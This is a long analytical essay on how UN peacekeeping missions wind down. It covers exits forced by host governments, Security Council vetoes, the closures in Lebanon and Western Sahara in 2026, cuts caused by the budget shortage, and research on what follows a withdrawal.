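Once a government has firmly withdrawn its consent, the mission can no longer use its benchmarks as conditions. It can still influence how it leaves, and the first thing to bargain for is more time. A government that wants the peacekeepers gone usually also wants an orderly exit, or at least the bases and some of the equipment, and may let the mission stay a few more months in return. The mission in Mali was in a poor position to bargain because its mandate was about to expire, which left both sides little time to talk.

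A departing mission also has to choose which work to continue until it leaves. Britain complained that the mission in Mali lost its task of protecting civilians three months before the target date for leaving, while thousands of its troops were still there. Those troops could not have patrolled as before, because they needed to protect themselves and their convoys, but they might still have sheltered people who fled to a base.

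Withdrawing by province keeps more choices open than a single deadline for the whole country. Congo's government could change its mind because the phase after South Kivu had not begun. Phased withdrawal also lets the Council test security at each stage, as in Sierra Leone. Day found that armed groups had become active again in some areas where MONUSCO had closed bases, and testing achieves little if the next phase goes ahead despite such results.

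Most of the useful preparation has to happen before a host government asks a mission to leave. Security Council Report recommends that the Council ask missions to plan for several exit scenarios, including a sudden end to the mandate. It also suggests concentrating on benchmarks that would prevent a gap in security and the rule of law, since a mission forced out early will not complete the full list of benchmarks. In Mali, such a plan could have covered a second route out if the one through Niger closed, the equipment that troops should remove or destroy first, and what to do with each base if two armed groups claimed it. It could also have identified the few tasks whose interruption would endanger lives soonest.

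Where no reliable national force can take over, the same study suggests helping communities better protect themselves, which the UN has done in Congo and South Sudan. Residents watch for approaching fighters, warn their neighbours and sometimes negotiate with local armed groups. Such arrangements can outlast a mission because they do not depend on its troops. They help against raids and cattle theft but are far less useful against an army with artillery, such as the one that besieged El Fasher.

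Missions have been slow to make emergency exit plans. They may not want to discuss leaving without an instruction from the Council or a request from the government. Security Council Report adds that UN headquarters also worries that raising the subject could suggest a departure is near. Armed groups might start preparing for it, and a government that had not thought of expelling the mission might begin to. The Council could reduce this risk by routinely requiring an emergency exit plan from every mission, so that no one could infer anything about a particular country from the existence of a plan. The details would have to stay confidential, because anyone hoping to seize the bases could use a list of which ones will close first.

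## Lebanon and Western Sahara: missions ended by votes, vetoes and money

Host governments forced UN missions out of Mali and Sudan, but a mission can also close while its host wants it to stay. A permanent member of the Security Council can veto a renewal because of a dispute that has little to do with the mission's work.

### Macedonia and Georgia

In February 1999 thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep about 1,000 peacekeepers on Macedonia's borders for another six months. China vetoed the extension a few weeks after Macedonia opened relations with Taiwan, and the mission's mandate expired three days later. China's ambassador gave a different reason, saying Macedonia was now stable and the UN had more urgent uses for its money. Within a month NATO was bombing neighbouring Yugoslavia, and hundreds of thousands of refugees from Kosovo soon crossed into Macedonia.

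Russia ended the UN mission in Georgia ten years later. The mission's observers, about 130 by the end, had monitored a ceasefire between Georgia and the breakaway region of Abkhazia since 1993. Russia fought a short war with Georgia in August 2008, then recognised Abkhazia as a separate state and would no longer accept a mandate that referred to Georgia's territorial integrity. On 15 June 2009 Western members proposed a two-week extension so that talks could continue, but Russia vetoed it and the mandate expired that night. The European Union already had monitors in Georgia, but the Abkhaz authorities kept them out of Abkhazia, so nobody replaced the UN observers there.

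### Lebanon: first a date, then a search for a replacement

The UN force in southern Lebanon dates from 1978, when Israel invaded the area. The Security Council enlarged it after the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah, an armed movement backed by Iran, and told it to help the Lebanese army keep other groups' weapons out of the border zone. Hezbollah built up a large arsenal there anyway. Israel and the United States concluded that the force had failed. Its defenders answered that disarming Hezbollah was the Lebanese army's job and that peacekeepers could only assist.

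By August 2025 another war had badly weakened Hezbollah, and American diplomats argued that Lebanon could take charge of its own south. They threatened to veto any renewal without an end date and got most of what they wanted. The other Council members secured a longer final term, which lasts 16 months instead of the usual 12 and ends on 31 December 2026. The Council also asked Secretary-General António Guterres to propose, by June 2026, how the UN might help to monitor the border and support the Lebanese army after the mission ends.

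The peacekeepers' mandate in Lebanon ends on the set date even if the Lebanese army is not ready. Keeping any of them longer, or sending a successor mission under a UN mandate, would require a new Security Council resolution, which the United States could veto. Guterres presented his options in June, but the Council had not agreed on any arrangement by 4 November, according to Global Issues' *UN peacekeeping chief warns of ‘security vacuum’ as Blue Helmets leave* (2026). About 7,500 peacekeepers were still serving in Lebanon then, eight weeks before their mandate was due to end.

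Jean-Pierre Lacroix, the UN peacekeeping chief, said on his return from Lebanon that President Joseph Aoun and Prime Minister Nawaf Salam feared a "security vacuum" in which nobody would stop a border incident from growing into a clash. The force passes messages between the Lebanese and Israeli armies, records violations and helps aid get through. Lacroix cautiously estimated that 10,000 people live between the Blue Line, which the UN drew in 2000 to mark Israel's withdrawal, and a newer defence line Israel has set up inside Lebanon. Their access to aid depends heavily on the peacekeepers.

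Lacroix runs the department that is losing the mission, so he has an interest in keeping it. Lebanon's leaders are more credible, because a government usually gains standing at home when foreign troops leave. Still, the force was in place through the wars of 2006 and 2023–24 and prevented neither. It is most useful as a go-between when both armies want to avoid a fight and need someone to explain a stray shot or a misplaced fence, and much less useful when one side has decided to attack.

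### Western Sahara: two drafts and no mandate

Morocco annexed most of Western Sahara, a desert territory on the Atlantic coast, when Spain gave up its colony in the mid-1970s. It took over the rest after Mauritania dropped its claim in 1979. The Polisario Front, an independence movement based in Algeria, fought Morocco until a ceasefire in 1991. The UN mission arrived that year to monitor the truce and organise a referendum in which the territory's people would choose between independence and integration with Morocco.

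The mission in Western Sahara had an unusually clear end state, since it could have left after the referendum. But Morocco and Polisario never agreed on who could vote, so the referendum was never held. The observers stayed to monitor the ceasefire along the berm, a sand wall that separates Moroccan-held land from the thinly populated east. The ceasefire broke down in 2020, but the Council went on renewing the mission every year.

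The United States changed that routine in 2025 by drafting a resolution that extended the mission to 31 October 2026 and made Morocco's 2007 plan for autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty the basis for talks. The draft also included a request to Guterres for a strategic review of the mandate within six months, according to Security Council Report's *Western Sahara* (2025). The Council adopted it by 11 votes to none, with three abstentions. Algeria, Polisario's main supporter, did not vote. The catalogue entry for UN Security Council's *Resolution 2797 (2025)* (2025) dates the vote to 31 October 2025. Security Council Report's later survey of peace operations gives 27 January, but the vote that day was on a mission in Yemen.

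*UN Security Council Enters Critical Phase in MINURSO Mandate Review* (Daoudi, 2026) reports that Council members discussed MINURSO in a closed session at the end of April 2026. By October the main dispute was about sovereignty. A week before the vote, The Rio Times' *Sahara Draft Text Ends UN Force on 30 April* (2026) described an American draft that would have ended peacekeeping on 30 April 2027 and halved the staff.

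Accounts differ on whether the final US draft kept the April closing date. Lederer (2026), in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, reported that the draft put to the vote would have closed the peacekeeping mission in April and created a political one. Western Sahara Resource Watch, a campaign group, instead reported in *US and Russia veto competing Western Sahara resolutions, leaving MINURSO’s future uncertain* that the draft would have renewed the mission until 31 October 2027 under a name without the word "referendum", with proposals to reduce its numbers to follow. The group links to a version dated the day before the vote, so the United States probably softened its text in the last week. On either account, Morocco's plan would have framed the talks and some observers would have stayed for at least six more months.

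Russia vetoed the American draft on 30 October 2026. It then put forward its own, a plain one-year extension, which also failed.

| Vote | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macedonia, February 1999 | Six more months | 13 | China | 1 |
| Georgia, June 2009 | Two more weeks | 10 | Russia | 4 |
| Western Sahara, October 2026, American draft | A changed mission | 11 | Russia | 3 |
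| Western Sahara, October 2026, Russian draft | One more year, unchanged | 3 | United States | 11 |

The Russian draft failed because it received only three of the nine votes it needed. Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026) and Lederer both report three votes in favour, one against and 11 abstentions, so the draft would have failed even if the United States had abstained. The UN's news service also attributes the defeat to the missing votes, although Western Sahara Resource Watch wrote of two vetoes.

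The distinction affects who bears responsibility. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, blamed the members that had not supported Moscow's draft, while his American counterpart, Mike Waltz, blamed the Russian veto. The totals imply that at least eight members voted for the American draft and then abstained on the Russian one. Six more votes for the Russian draft would have forced the United States either to veto a simple renewal publicly or to let it through. Russia could have abstained on the American draft, as it had on every renewal since 2018. A short extension might have given members time to reach a compromise, as a series of them did for the police mission in Bosnia in 2002. The Council agreed no extension, and the mandate expired at midnight on 31 October, after 35 years, although no member had proposed closing the mission that night.

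Morocco's royal palace welcomed the result, complained that the mission had failed to monitor the ceasefire, and declared the UN political process suspended. Polisario regretted the mission's end but thanked Russia for the veto, because it thought the American text would have legitimised Moroccan rule. The mission was originally set up to organise a vote on independence. Morocco, which holds most of the territory, can do without it, but Polisario has lost the main UN presence there. Guterres said that the people of the territory keep their right to self-determination, and his envoy, Staffan de Mistura, continues to mediate.

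### What liquidation involves

On 1 November the mission became a liquidation team under the UN's Department of Operational Support. According to allAfrica's *UN 'Stands Ready' to Keep Supporting Peace Efforts As Minurso Mission Ends* (2026), the team oversees the return of equipment to the countries that lent it and disposes of UN property. It has no authority to monitor a ceasefire. The liquidation is small by UN standards. Associated Press' *UN's peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara enters liquidation phase after mandate expires* (2026) reports that there are about 160 military observers to send home, 180 civilian and affiliated staff to release, and about 13 sites to close.

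On 2 December the last 30 observers left the five sites east of the berm, ending the UN presence on that side. Another 41 peacekeepers had already gone home, and those at the four western sites were to follow within weeks, according to The North Africa Post's *Sahara* (2026). The UN thanked both parties for their cooperation.

The departure has not so far led to fighting over vacated bases, as happened in Mali. The sites in Western Sahara were small, and the berm already divided the land between the two sides. But one calm month is weak evidence about the longer-term risk, because low-level fighting continues and no impartial observers will be there to establish who started a larger clash.

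### How a mission shrinks while its mandate stays the same

The mission in Western Sahara already had far fewer than its 534 authorised personnel when it closed, with the liquidation figures adding up to about 340. Such a gap can have several causes, but the most important recent one across the UN has been a shortage of cash.

For the 2025 cuts, Guterres ordered a 15 percent reduction in mission spending. Troops and police make up about 46 percent of mission budgets, so sending a quarter of them home saves at most 11.5 percent, or roughly three-quarters of the reduction he ordered. The first year's saving is smaller because battalions leave partway through the year and the UN has to pay for their flights.

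A cut in troops can reduce patrols by a larger percentage. Suppose a battalion of 800 soldiers needs 400 to guard and run its bases and sends the other 400 on patrol. If it loses 200 soldiers and keeps every base open, only 200 remain for patrols, so a 25% cut in troops halves the patrols that residents see. The commander can close a base to free more soldiers, but the mission then gives up the area around it. Either way, the mandate still requires the mission to protect civilians, and the Council has not voted on the change.

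Unlike the phased reductions in Sierra Leone, cuts forced by a cash shortage depend on when member states fail to pay, not on conditions in the country. In South Sudan, peacekeepers had to cut spending while the country was sliding back into war, and the government made the cuts harder to carry out, according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2026). Early in 2026, the government also reportedly ordered peacekeepers out of three counties where its army was planning an offensive.

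The shortage continued into 2026. The UN expected to run out of cash in July unless members paid, and Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse". Both parties in the US Congress had backed a budget that covered the American contributions, but it was uncertain whether the administration would release the money. The administration had cancelled part of the previous year's funding, citing "mission failures". Waltz promised a first payment in February without naming a sum. Missions were still working in November, so the worst forecast did not fully come true.

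The savings of 2026 are hard to separate from political decisions to close missions. The force in Lebanon fell from more than 10,000 peacekeepers in mid-2025 to 7,500, which reflects both the cash cuts and the approaching end date. In January the Council extended a small political mission in Yemen, which monitored a truce around the port of Hodeidah, for a final two months and passed its tasks to the UN envoy. The United States had wanted that mission closed since the previous July.

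A lack of money can also prevent anyone else from taking over. In December 2023 the Council agreed that African Union missions could get up to 75 percent of their budgets from UN members' compulsory contributions. Supporters tried to apply this to the African Union force in Somalia in 2025, but American opposition stopped them. By early 2026 no mission had received funding under the arrangement.

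### Abyei: benchmarks for staying

Abyei is a small territory that both Sudan and South Sudan claim. UN peacekeepers have patrolled it since 2011, when the two sides agreed to withdraw their forces and set up a joint police service. Neither has fully done so. On 14 November 2025, in Resolution 2802, the Security Council renewed the force for a year and made its future depend on both governments' progress towards benchmarks that draw on their 2011 commitments.

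An unmet benchmark became a reason to leave Abyei, whereas in Sierra Leone or Bosnia it had been a reason to stay. This change answers the objection to Clinton's benchmarks in Bosnia that local politicians could keep foreign troops in place by obstructing progress. If Sudan and South Sudan value the force, they now have a reason to keep their promises.

The threat of withdrawal works only on governments that want the peacekeepers and are able to act. Sudan's army has been fighting a civil war since 2023, and South Sudan is close to another. Progress also requires both governments, so either one, even one that wants to send its own soldiers into Abyei, can bring about the withdrawal by doing nothing. Abyei's residents, who control neither army, would lose protection.

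In March 2026 Security Council Report judged the prospects for meaningful progress "bleak". South Sudan had asked the African Union to discuss Abyei at its February summit, but the fighting in Sudan showed no sign of easing. At the start of November, with the renewal due that month, the peacekeepers were having to adapt to drone attacks. The Council's own condition left it with an awkward choice. Renewing the force without progress would show both governments that the Council would not enforce the condition, but ending the force would remove the buffer while both countries were unstable.

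### Should missions without results end?

The United States has reasons beyond saving money for wanting to close missions. Since January 2025 the Trump administration has called for the UN to go "back to basics", with strategic reviews and clear benchmarks for each mission and closure for those that do not work. Tammy Bruce, the deputy American ambassador, told the Council in January 2026 that it should examine every political mission as critically as it had the one in Hodeidah. In October the American delegate called the status quo in Western Sahara unacceptable. The reasoning is that a mission can make a stalemate comfortable, so the parties avoid a hard compromise and the Council renews the mandate each year out of habit instead of making a hard decision.

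Western Sahara gives this argument some support. The mission there cost more than $62 million a year, had not organised its referendum in 35 years, and was monitoring a ceasefire that no longer held. The United States also backed new foreign forces for Haiti and Gaza in 2025, so it does not oppose such forces in general, though neither was a UN peacekeeping operation.

Several Council members replied that benchmarks could be out of step with conditions on the ground and that a hurried drawdown was dangerous. It is also debatable whether the mission was to blame for the lack of a referendum in Western Sahara. The UN could not hold one while Morocco and Polisario disagreed about who could vote, and by 2025 the Council had stopped mentioning one in its resolution. The main purpose of a force that separates two sides is to prevent fighting, and large-scale war did not return to Western Sahara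 between 1991 and 2020. The observers may deserve only part of the credit, but judging the mission only by whether it held a referendum ignores their contribution.

The United States is both the leading critic of these missions and the largest debtor to the peacekeeping budget. When it withholds money because missions have failed, the missions send soldiers home and patrol less, so the next review is likely to find weaker results. Lack of money does not explain the failure in Western Sahara, where the referendum had stalled decades before the shortage. It matters more in South Sudan, where a review comparing the mission's record with its mandate would also have to take into account how many troops the UN could still afford to keep there.

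## East Timor and the evidence on what follows a withdrawal

In February 2005 the United States told the Security Council that East Timor no longer needed peacekeepers, and the mission there closed that May. A year later the country's soldiers and police were shooting at each other in the capital. East Timor became a standard warning against leaving too soon, but one case can't show how often trouble follows a withdrawal or whether the withdrawal causes it. Researchers have only recently begun to study those questions across many countries.

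### The exit of 2005

East Timor, officially Timor-Leste, is half of an island north of Australia. Indonesia invaded it in 1975. When its people voted for independence in August 1999, militias backed by the Indonesian army burned much of the country. An Australian-led force restored order, and the UN governed the territory from that October until independence on 20 May 2002. The vote had already settled who would take over, so the UN avoided the trouble over final status that it had in Kosovo.

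A peacekeeping operation with up to 5,000 troops and 1,250 police stayed on to support the new state. It was to hand over all defence and policing within two years. Riots in the capital, Dili, in December 2002 led the Council to slow the troop cuts, but the Timorese took over security in May 2004 as planned. By early 2005 the mission had 310 soldiers for backup, 42 military liaison officers and 157 police trainers.

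Kofi Annan then asked for one more year with a smaller mission, keeping 144 of the backup soldiers, 35 liaison officers and 40 police trainers, according to the United Nations' *Tangible Progress Made Building Timor-Leste's Democratic Institutions* (2005). His envoy, Sukehiro Hasegawa, warned that leaving on schedule might present the country with "insurmountable challenges", according to UN News' *UN pullout would leave Timor-Leste facing insurmountable challenges, Security Council told* (2005).

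Hasegawa worried mostly about the border, where some 300 Timorese police faced 1,500 Indonesian troops and armed men with possible militia links had recently crossed. Annan's report also mentioned clashes between the Timorese army and police, but described the country as calm overall. East Timor's foreign minister, José Ramos-Horta, asked for more trainers than Annan had proposed. He did not ask to keep the mission's 125-member response unit, because the country had never needed to use it.

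The United States suggested a political mission instead, and in April 2005 the UN Security Council created one for a year, until 20 May 2006 (*Resolution 1599 (2005)*). The peacekeeping operation closed on 20 May 2005.

### The crisis of 2006

In January 2006 a group of soldiers, mostly from the west of the country, petitioned their commanders about discrimination in favour of easterners, and in February they left their barracks. The *Report of the United Nations Independent Special Commission of Inquiry for Timor-Leste* (2006) records that the army dismissed 591 of them in March, roughly two-fifths of its strength, and that President Xanana Gusmão criticised the dismissals in a speech that also raised the division between east and west. According to the report, five people died when a demonstration by the dismissed men turned violent on 28 April.

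Government ministers then helped spread the fighting. Interior Minister Rogério Lobato gave groups of civilians weapons from the border police, and the defence minister knew that the army was arming other civilians. On 25 May soldiers fought police around the national police headquarters. UN staff arranged a ceasefire and were escorting the disarmed police away when soldiers opened fire. Eight unarmed officers died, according to Human Rights Watch's *East Timor*.

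The deaths in the commission's chronology add up to 33. The violence drove 155,000 people from their homes (UN News' *UN's Timor-Leste mission extended briefly while Council mulls future options* (2006)), or about 15 percent of the population.

The UN's political office was still in Dili. In January Hasegawa had told the Council that the office had had a productive five months and was preparing to hand over its work, the United Nations reported. Early in May most Council members supported a new UN presence to succeed the office, but the United States called Annan's proposal untimely and preferred a one-month extension (United Nations). The Council chose the extension, without which the office would have closed five days before soldiers shot the police officers.

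### Would a longer stay have prevented it?

Australian troops began landing on 25 May at the government's request, and the fighting between the army and police stopped within days, although gangs kept burning houses for weeks. This is good evidence that a few hundred armed peacekeepers already in Dili could have saved lives, and they might have deterred the attack on the police headquarters.

But nobody had proposed keeping a force able to separate the army from the police. The 144 soldiers in Annan's plan were meant mainly to support liaison work on the border, and they would have stayed for a year, until 20 May 2006. Such a force would have had to stay through a calm year to guard against a threat the Council had hardly debated.

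A longer stay would also have done little about the cause of the crisis. The commission largely blamed frail institutions and a weak rule of law, which had developed while the UN was present. The UN had built the police partly from officers who had served under Indonesia, and the army came from the guerrillas who had fought Indonesia. Neither the UN nor the new government clearly defined each force's role. More of the same UN training would probably have left the two forces better equipped but no less hostile to each other.

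The UN's next mission supports this view. The Council created it in August 2006, with up to 1,608 police, while the Australian-led troops stayed outside UN command (Security Council Report's *Timor-Leste* (2006)). In February 2008 rebels led by Alfredo Reinado, a major who had deserted during the crisis, shot and badly wounded Ramos-Horta, by then president. The foreign forces did not prevent the attack, but this time the army and police worked together afterwards and the country stayed calm.

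### The exit of 2012

Before its second departure, the UN returned policing to the Timorese district by district and unit by unit, starting in May 2009. To take over a district, the police had to show that they could respond to local threats, that at least 80 percent of eligible officers had passed their final certification, and that they had basic equipment and a stable command. The last units took over in March 2011, and UN police stayed to support them through the 2012 elections.

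Taur Matan Ruak won the presidency in 2012. He had commanded the army in 2006, and the UN inquiry had recommended prosecuting him for illegally transferring weapons to civilians (UN News' *UN commission of inquiry issues report on violent crisis that shook Timor-Leste* (2006)). The year's parliamentary election was also peaceful, and the mission closed on 31 December. East Timor has had political deadlocks since then but no violence comparable to that of 2006.

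The second exit was better prepared than the first, but the government was also far richer. It used oil and gas revenue to pay off the people with the strongest grievances, through pensions for veterans, grants for displaced families and about $8,000 for each of the dismissed soldiers. The handover criteria may have improved the police, but these payments were not part of them.

Even people who ran the same operation disagree about its results. In *Assessing the (Post-Exit) Legacies of Peacekeeping Operations*, Richard Caplan quotes two former officials of the UN administration in East Timor, one of whom called the country an undeniable success and the other a failed state.

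### How often wars return

For years officials justified longer missions with the claim that half of all countries emerging from civil war go back to war within five years. The figure came from the economist Paul Collier and colleagues, whose World Bank book *Breaking the Conflict Trap* (2003) put the risk at 44 percent. In *What's in a Figure?* (2007), Astri Suhrke and Ingrid Samset traced the number through UN documents and showed that it was far too high. Collier's later work implied a risk of a little over 20 percent.

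Collier also found that nearly half of all civil wars are relapses, which is compatible with the lower figure. Suppose 100 countries have recently ended a war. If 20 of them go back to war and 20 other countries have a war for the first time, half of the 40 new wars are relapses, even though only a fifth of the post-war countries relapsed.

These figures count from the end of the war and include countries that never had a mission, so they don't measure what happens after peacekeepers leave. Two well-known studies come closer by testing whether peacekeepers make a difference. Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis's *International Peacebuilding* (2000) examined 124 civil wars since 1944 and counted a case as a success if, two years after the war, fighting had not resumed and the country had at least minimal political openness. Countries with a large UN mission that also rebuilt institutions did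 better. Virginia Page Fortna's *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008) covered ceasefires in civil wars from 1989 to 1999 and found that peacekeepers cut the risk of another war by more than half, even though they tend to go to the harder cases.

Two years after a war, however, the peacekeepers are often still there. Gledhill (2020) points out in *The Pieces Kept After Peace Is Kept* that studies of how long peace lasts do not usually examine separately the countries that peacekeepers have left. These studies would count a mission as a success even if it prevented war only while it was there.

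### Why raw relapse rates mislead

Missions don't leave at random, which complicates the obvious remedy of comparing countries they have left with countries where they remain. The Council tends to withdraw missions early from places that are already calm and to keep them where it expects trouble, unless the host government expels them.

Imagine 100 missions, half in easy countries and half in hard ones. In an easy country, the risk of relapse over five years is 10 percent if the mission stays and 20 percent if it leaves. In a hard country, it is 40 percent if the mission stays and 60 percent if it leaves. Leaving therefore raises the risk in both kinds of country. Now suppose 50 of the missions leave.

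| Which missions leave | Relapses where missions left | Relapses where missions stayed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 easy cases and 10 hard ones | 14 of 50 (28%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| 10 easy cases and 40 hard ones | 26 of 50 (52%) | 8 of 50 (16%) |

The risks are the same in both rows, and only the missions that leave differ. In the first row, the Council withdraws from the calm countries, and leaving looks safer than staying. In the second, governments in the violent countries expel their missions, and leaving appears to raise the risk by 36 percentage points, when its true effect is 10 or 20.

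Both patterns occur. The UN cut its troops in Sierra Leone after the rebels had been beaten, whereas Mali and Sudan expelled missions during wars. The Norwegian Refugee Council's *Protection after UN peacekeeping mission departures* describes political and budgetary pressure now forcing missions out while violence remains high. A rise in relapses after exits in the 2020s would not by itself prove that the UN has become worse at leaving. It would at least help to compare only exits with the same trigger, using categories such as those of ZIF (2021), a German centre for peace operations.

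Caplan recommends comparing countries that peacekeepers have left with similar countries that had a war but no mission, and with others that still have a mission. This is difficult because there are so few cases. When he wrote in 2020, fewer than 30 multidimensional UN missions, which combine security with work such as elections and police reform, had closed since 1990. Researchers can also match countries only on what they can measure, and no dataset will show that Council members withdrew a mission because of, for example, a confidential report that a rebel leader was ready to retire.

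Withdrawals caused by events outside the host country offer a better test. The cash shortage of 2025 cut troop numbers in many missions at once, for reasons unrelated to local conditions. Commanders still chose which bases to close, so the comparison will be imperfect, but it should be more informative than comparing Sierra Leone with Mali.

### Security

A research group at Oxford set out to fill part of this gap. After Exit's *About the project* describes a plan to follow countries for five years after a mission closes, using national statistics, interviews, and surveys in Liberia, Côte d'Ivoire and Haiti. The widest-ranging results come from Meiske and Ruggeri, in *What is the State of the State when UN Peacekeeping Operations Leave?*. They examined UN missions of more than 1,000 troops that had been sent to civil conflicts since the end of the Cold War and had since closed. For each indicator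 they estimated the trend during the mission, any sudden change in the year of withdrawal, and the trend over the next ten years. A selection:

| Indicator | During the mission | Year of withdrawal | Ten years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Down | No change | No change |
| Physical integrity (freedom from torture and political killing) | Up | Up | Down |
| Democracy scores | Up | No change | Down |
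| Free and fair elections | Up | No change | Down |
| Civil liberties | Up | Up | Down |
| Rule of law | No change | No change | No change |
| GDP | Up | Down | Up |
| Trade | Up | Up | Down |

On average, conflict did not increase after missions left, but people's protection from abuse declined. The sample contains only countries that peacekeepers left, so it can't show what would have happened if they had stayed. An average can also hide a few disasters, such as the war that reached Darfur after its mission closed.

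Studies of smaller areas give a less reassuring picture. Kissling and Smidt's *(UN-)Protected Elections* (2023) covers provinces and similar regions in every African country that hosted a UN mission between 2001 and 2017. They expected more electoral violence after local troop cuts around elections, but instead found spikes in political violence more broadly. For a mission that plans to leave soon after a vote, the danger may therefore come from armed groups with little interest in the election.

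Zeng's *In Search of Lost Peace* (2025) divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres wide and followed them from 1994 to 2020. A deadly clash became less likely once peacekeepers arrived, by about 10 percentage points in the first year and 20 points after ten years. But deaths rose eight to ten years after arrival. Together, these results suggest fewer but deadlier clashes.

Zeng links the rise in deaths to phased withdrawal. However, the estimates count years from the peacekeepers' arrival, not from their departure. The average stay was about six years, so by the eighth year many squares, but not all, had lost their peacekeepers. Zeng also acknowledges that conditions in the conflict often influence the decision to withdraw.

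Cil, Fjelde and colleagues, in *Do the Lights Stay on?*, cite a survey by Han Dorussen in East Timor, which found that peacekeeping had improved people's sense of security even after the peacekeepers had left. Runge (2026), in *Leaving on a High Note?*, writes that research on the first months after a departure, when a gap in protection would be most dangerous, is still at an early stage, and that violence can shape an exit as well as follow from it.

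### Democracy and the state

An earlier study, Di Salvatore and Ruggeri's *UN Peace Operations Withdrawals and State Capacity*, seems to contradict Meiske and Ruggeri on democracy. It covered at most 16 UN missions in countries that had been through a civil war, and compared conditions up to five years before the peacekeepers arrived with conditions up to five years after the number of uniformed personnel fell below 100. On average, countries scored higher on the Polity index, a common measure of democracy, after the UN left. Infant mortality had also fallen, though it was falling across the developing world anyway. The state's control of its territory improved on average too, but this estimate is very uncertain.

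The two findings can both be true. The later study followed countries for ten years instead of five. A country may be more democratic five years after a mission than it was during its war, and still be sliding back from a peak it reached while the mission was there. Cambodia, for example, held a competitive election under the UN in 1993 and became steadily more authoritarian afterwards. Caplan concludes from the work of the political scientist Kheang Un that the UN's neglect of the rule of law and later events both contributed to that turn.

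The evidence is weaker for the rule of law. An online summary of Meiske and Ruggeri's brief refers to a risk of decline in both democracy and the rule of law, but their estimates show no change in the rule of law in any period, including while the missions were present. That is a poor result for operations that spent so much effort on courts and police.

### The economy

Large missions spend money locally on housing, drivers, translators and restaurants. *The Promise and Peril of Peacekeeping Economies* (Beber, Gilligan and colleagues, 2019) compared countries and found higher growth while UN missions were present. Cil and colleagues report that the same study found a sharp drop in growth once the missions ended. Meiske and Ruggeri's results suggest that the shock may be short, since GDP fell in the year of withdrawal but rose over the following decade.

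Cil and colleagues used satellite images of lights at night, which tend to get brighter as an area grows richer. They divided African countries that had UN missions in civil conflicts between 1994 and 2012 into squares about 50 kilometres wide. Five years after peacekeepers left, the brightest spot in a square was about 1.5 points brighter, on a scale from 0 to 63, than it would have been without peacekeepers. However, the lights dimmed relative to squares that still had peacekeepers, partly because the bases' own lights were gone. Areas close to large deployments also grew more slowly, so part of the gain may have displaced growth in neighbouring areas.

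Zeng found the opposite, a significant fall in light after phased withdrawal. Zeng's data ran seven years longer, and the main comparison left out squares that had seen neither fighting nor peacekeepers. It also allowed for different trends in each country, so a country's general recovery was less likely to be mistaken for an effect of peacekeeping. These differences make the more optimistic result less secure, although neither study can fully separate the effect of leaving from the reasons for leaving. Cil and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their study.

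National figures and satellite images can't show which households lose economically when a mission leaves. Gledhill and Sabrina Karim surveyed 1,325 people in Monrovia, Liberia's capital, in early 2020, almost two years after the UN mission closed. *Boon, Bane, or Business as Usual* reports that 71 percent thought their household's economic situation had worsened since the mission left, 19 percent saw no change and 9 percent saw an improvement.

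The mission's departure was only one of Liberia's problems. The economy had not fully recovered from Ebola and a fall in commodity prices, a new government had just taken office, and inflation reached about 27 percent in 2019. Gledhill and Karim therefore treat their results as associations, not as proof that the withdrawal caused the decline. The differences between households are more informative than the total. People with no economic ties to the mission had a 64 percent chance of reporting a decline, compared with 80 percent for those with the most ties.

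People who had mostly used US dollars in daily trade were most clearly worse off, and few of them had sold anything directly to the UN. Gledhill and Karim suggest that the mission's suppliers may have had skills they could use elsewhere. Money from relatives abroad and help from charities seemed to protect households, but savings did not, perhaps because people had invested them in businesses just as the economy shrank. Before it left, the UN mission ran job fairs for its local staff, but these did not help the much larger group who had depended on it indirectly.

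## Why exit conditions slip: the cases compared

How a country fares after a mission leaves depends partly on why the mission left. In this table, "nine votes" means that nine Security Council members vote in favor and no permanent member casts a veto.

| Mission | Date or conditions | Who judged | Default rule | Who could block exit | What triggered exit | Did a mission return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
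| Eastern Slavonia, UN administration | Date | Nobody; the founding agreement fixed it | Lapses | Nine votes, against Croatia's wishes | The date, 1998 | No |
| Bosnia, NATO troops | Two dates, then ten conditions | Contributing governments | Lapses | Contributing governments | Handover to an EU force, 2004 | Foreign troops never left |
| Afghanistan, US troops | Date, with conditions on the Taliban | United States | Continues | US president | President's decision, 2021 | No |
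| Bosnia, High Representative | Seven conditions | Steering Board | Continues | A few Steering Board members | Still open | – |
| Kosovo, UN mission | Political settlement | Security Council | Continues | Any permanent member | Still open | – |
| Gaza, Board of Peace | Date and Palestinian reforms | Not specified | Lapses, end of 2027 | Nine votes | Still open | – |
| Sierra Leone | Benchmarks | Council, on UN reports | Lapses | Nine votes | Council decision, 2005 | No |
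| Liberia | Benchmarks | Council, on UN reports | Lapses | Nine votes | Council decision, 2018 | No |
| Haiti, justice mission | Date and 46 indicators | Council, on UN reports | Lapses | Nine votes | The date, 2019 | Yes, non-UN forces from 2024 |
| East Timor, first exit | Date | Security Council | Lapses | Nine votes | The date, 2005 | Yes, 2006 |
| Darfur | Date and benchmarks | Security Council | Lapses | Nine votes | Council let the mandate run out, 2020 | No |
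| Mali | None applied | Government of Mali | Lapses | Nobody in practice | Government's demand, 2023 | No |
| Congo | 18 benchmarks | Government, mission and Council | Lapses | Nine votes, with the government's consent | Still open | – |
| Lebanon | Date | Nobody | Lapses, end of 2026 | Nine votes | US veto threat, 2025 | Still closing |
| Western Sahara | Referendum | Security Council | Lapses | Nine votes | Two failed drafts, 2026 | No |

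None of these missions closed because the country had met every written condition. Sierra Leone came closest, although its army still lacked vehicles and radios. Day judged that timetables made in New York drove the final stage in Liberia far more than any assessment of the benchmarks. The Liberian government wanted the mission to stay for one final year, the United States wanted it to stay longer, and France, Russia and Britain wanted to end its enforcement powers as soon as possible.

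Missions also last longer now. In ZIF's *Dashboard Exit and Transition in Peace Operations* (2021), which covers 168 UN and EU operations, the average length of UN peacekeeping missions rises from two years for those that ended in the 1990s to 7.8 years for those that ended in the 2010s. Part of this rise comes from how missions are counted, because the Council used to close a mission and create a successor, but later preferred to give the existing mission new tasks.

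### Long lists

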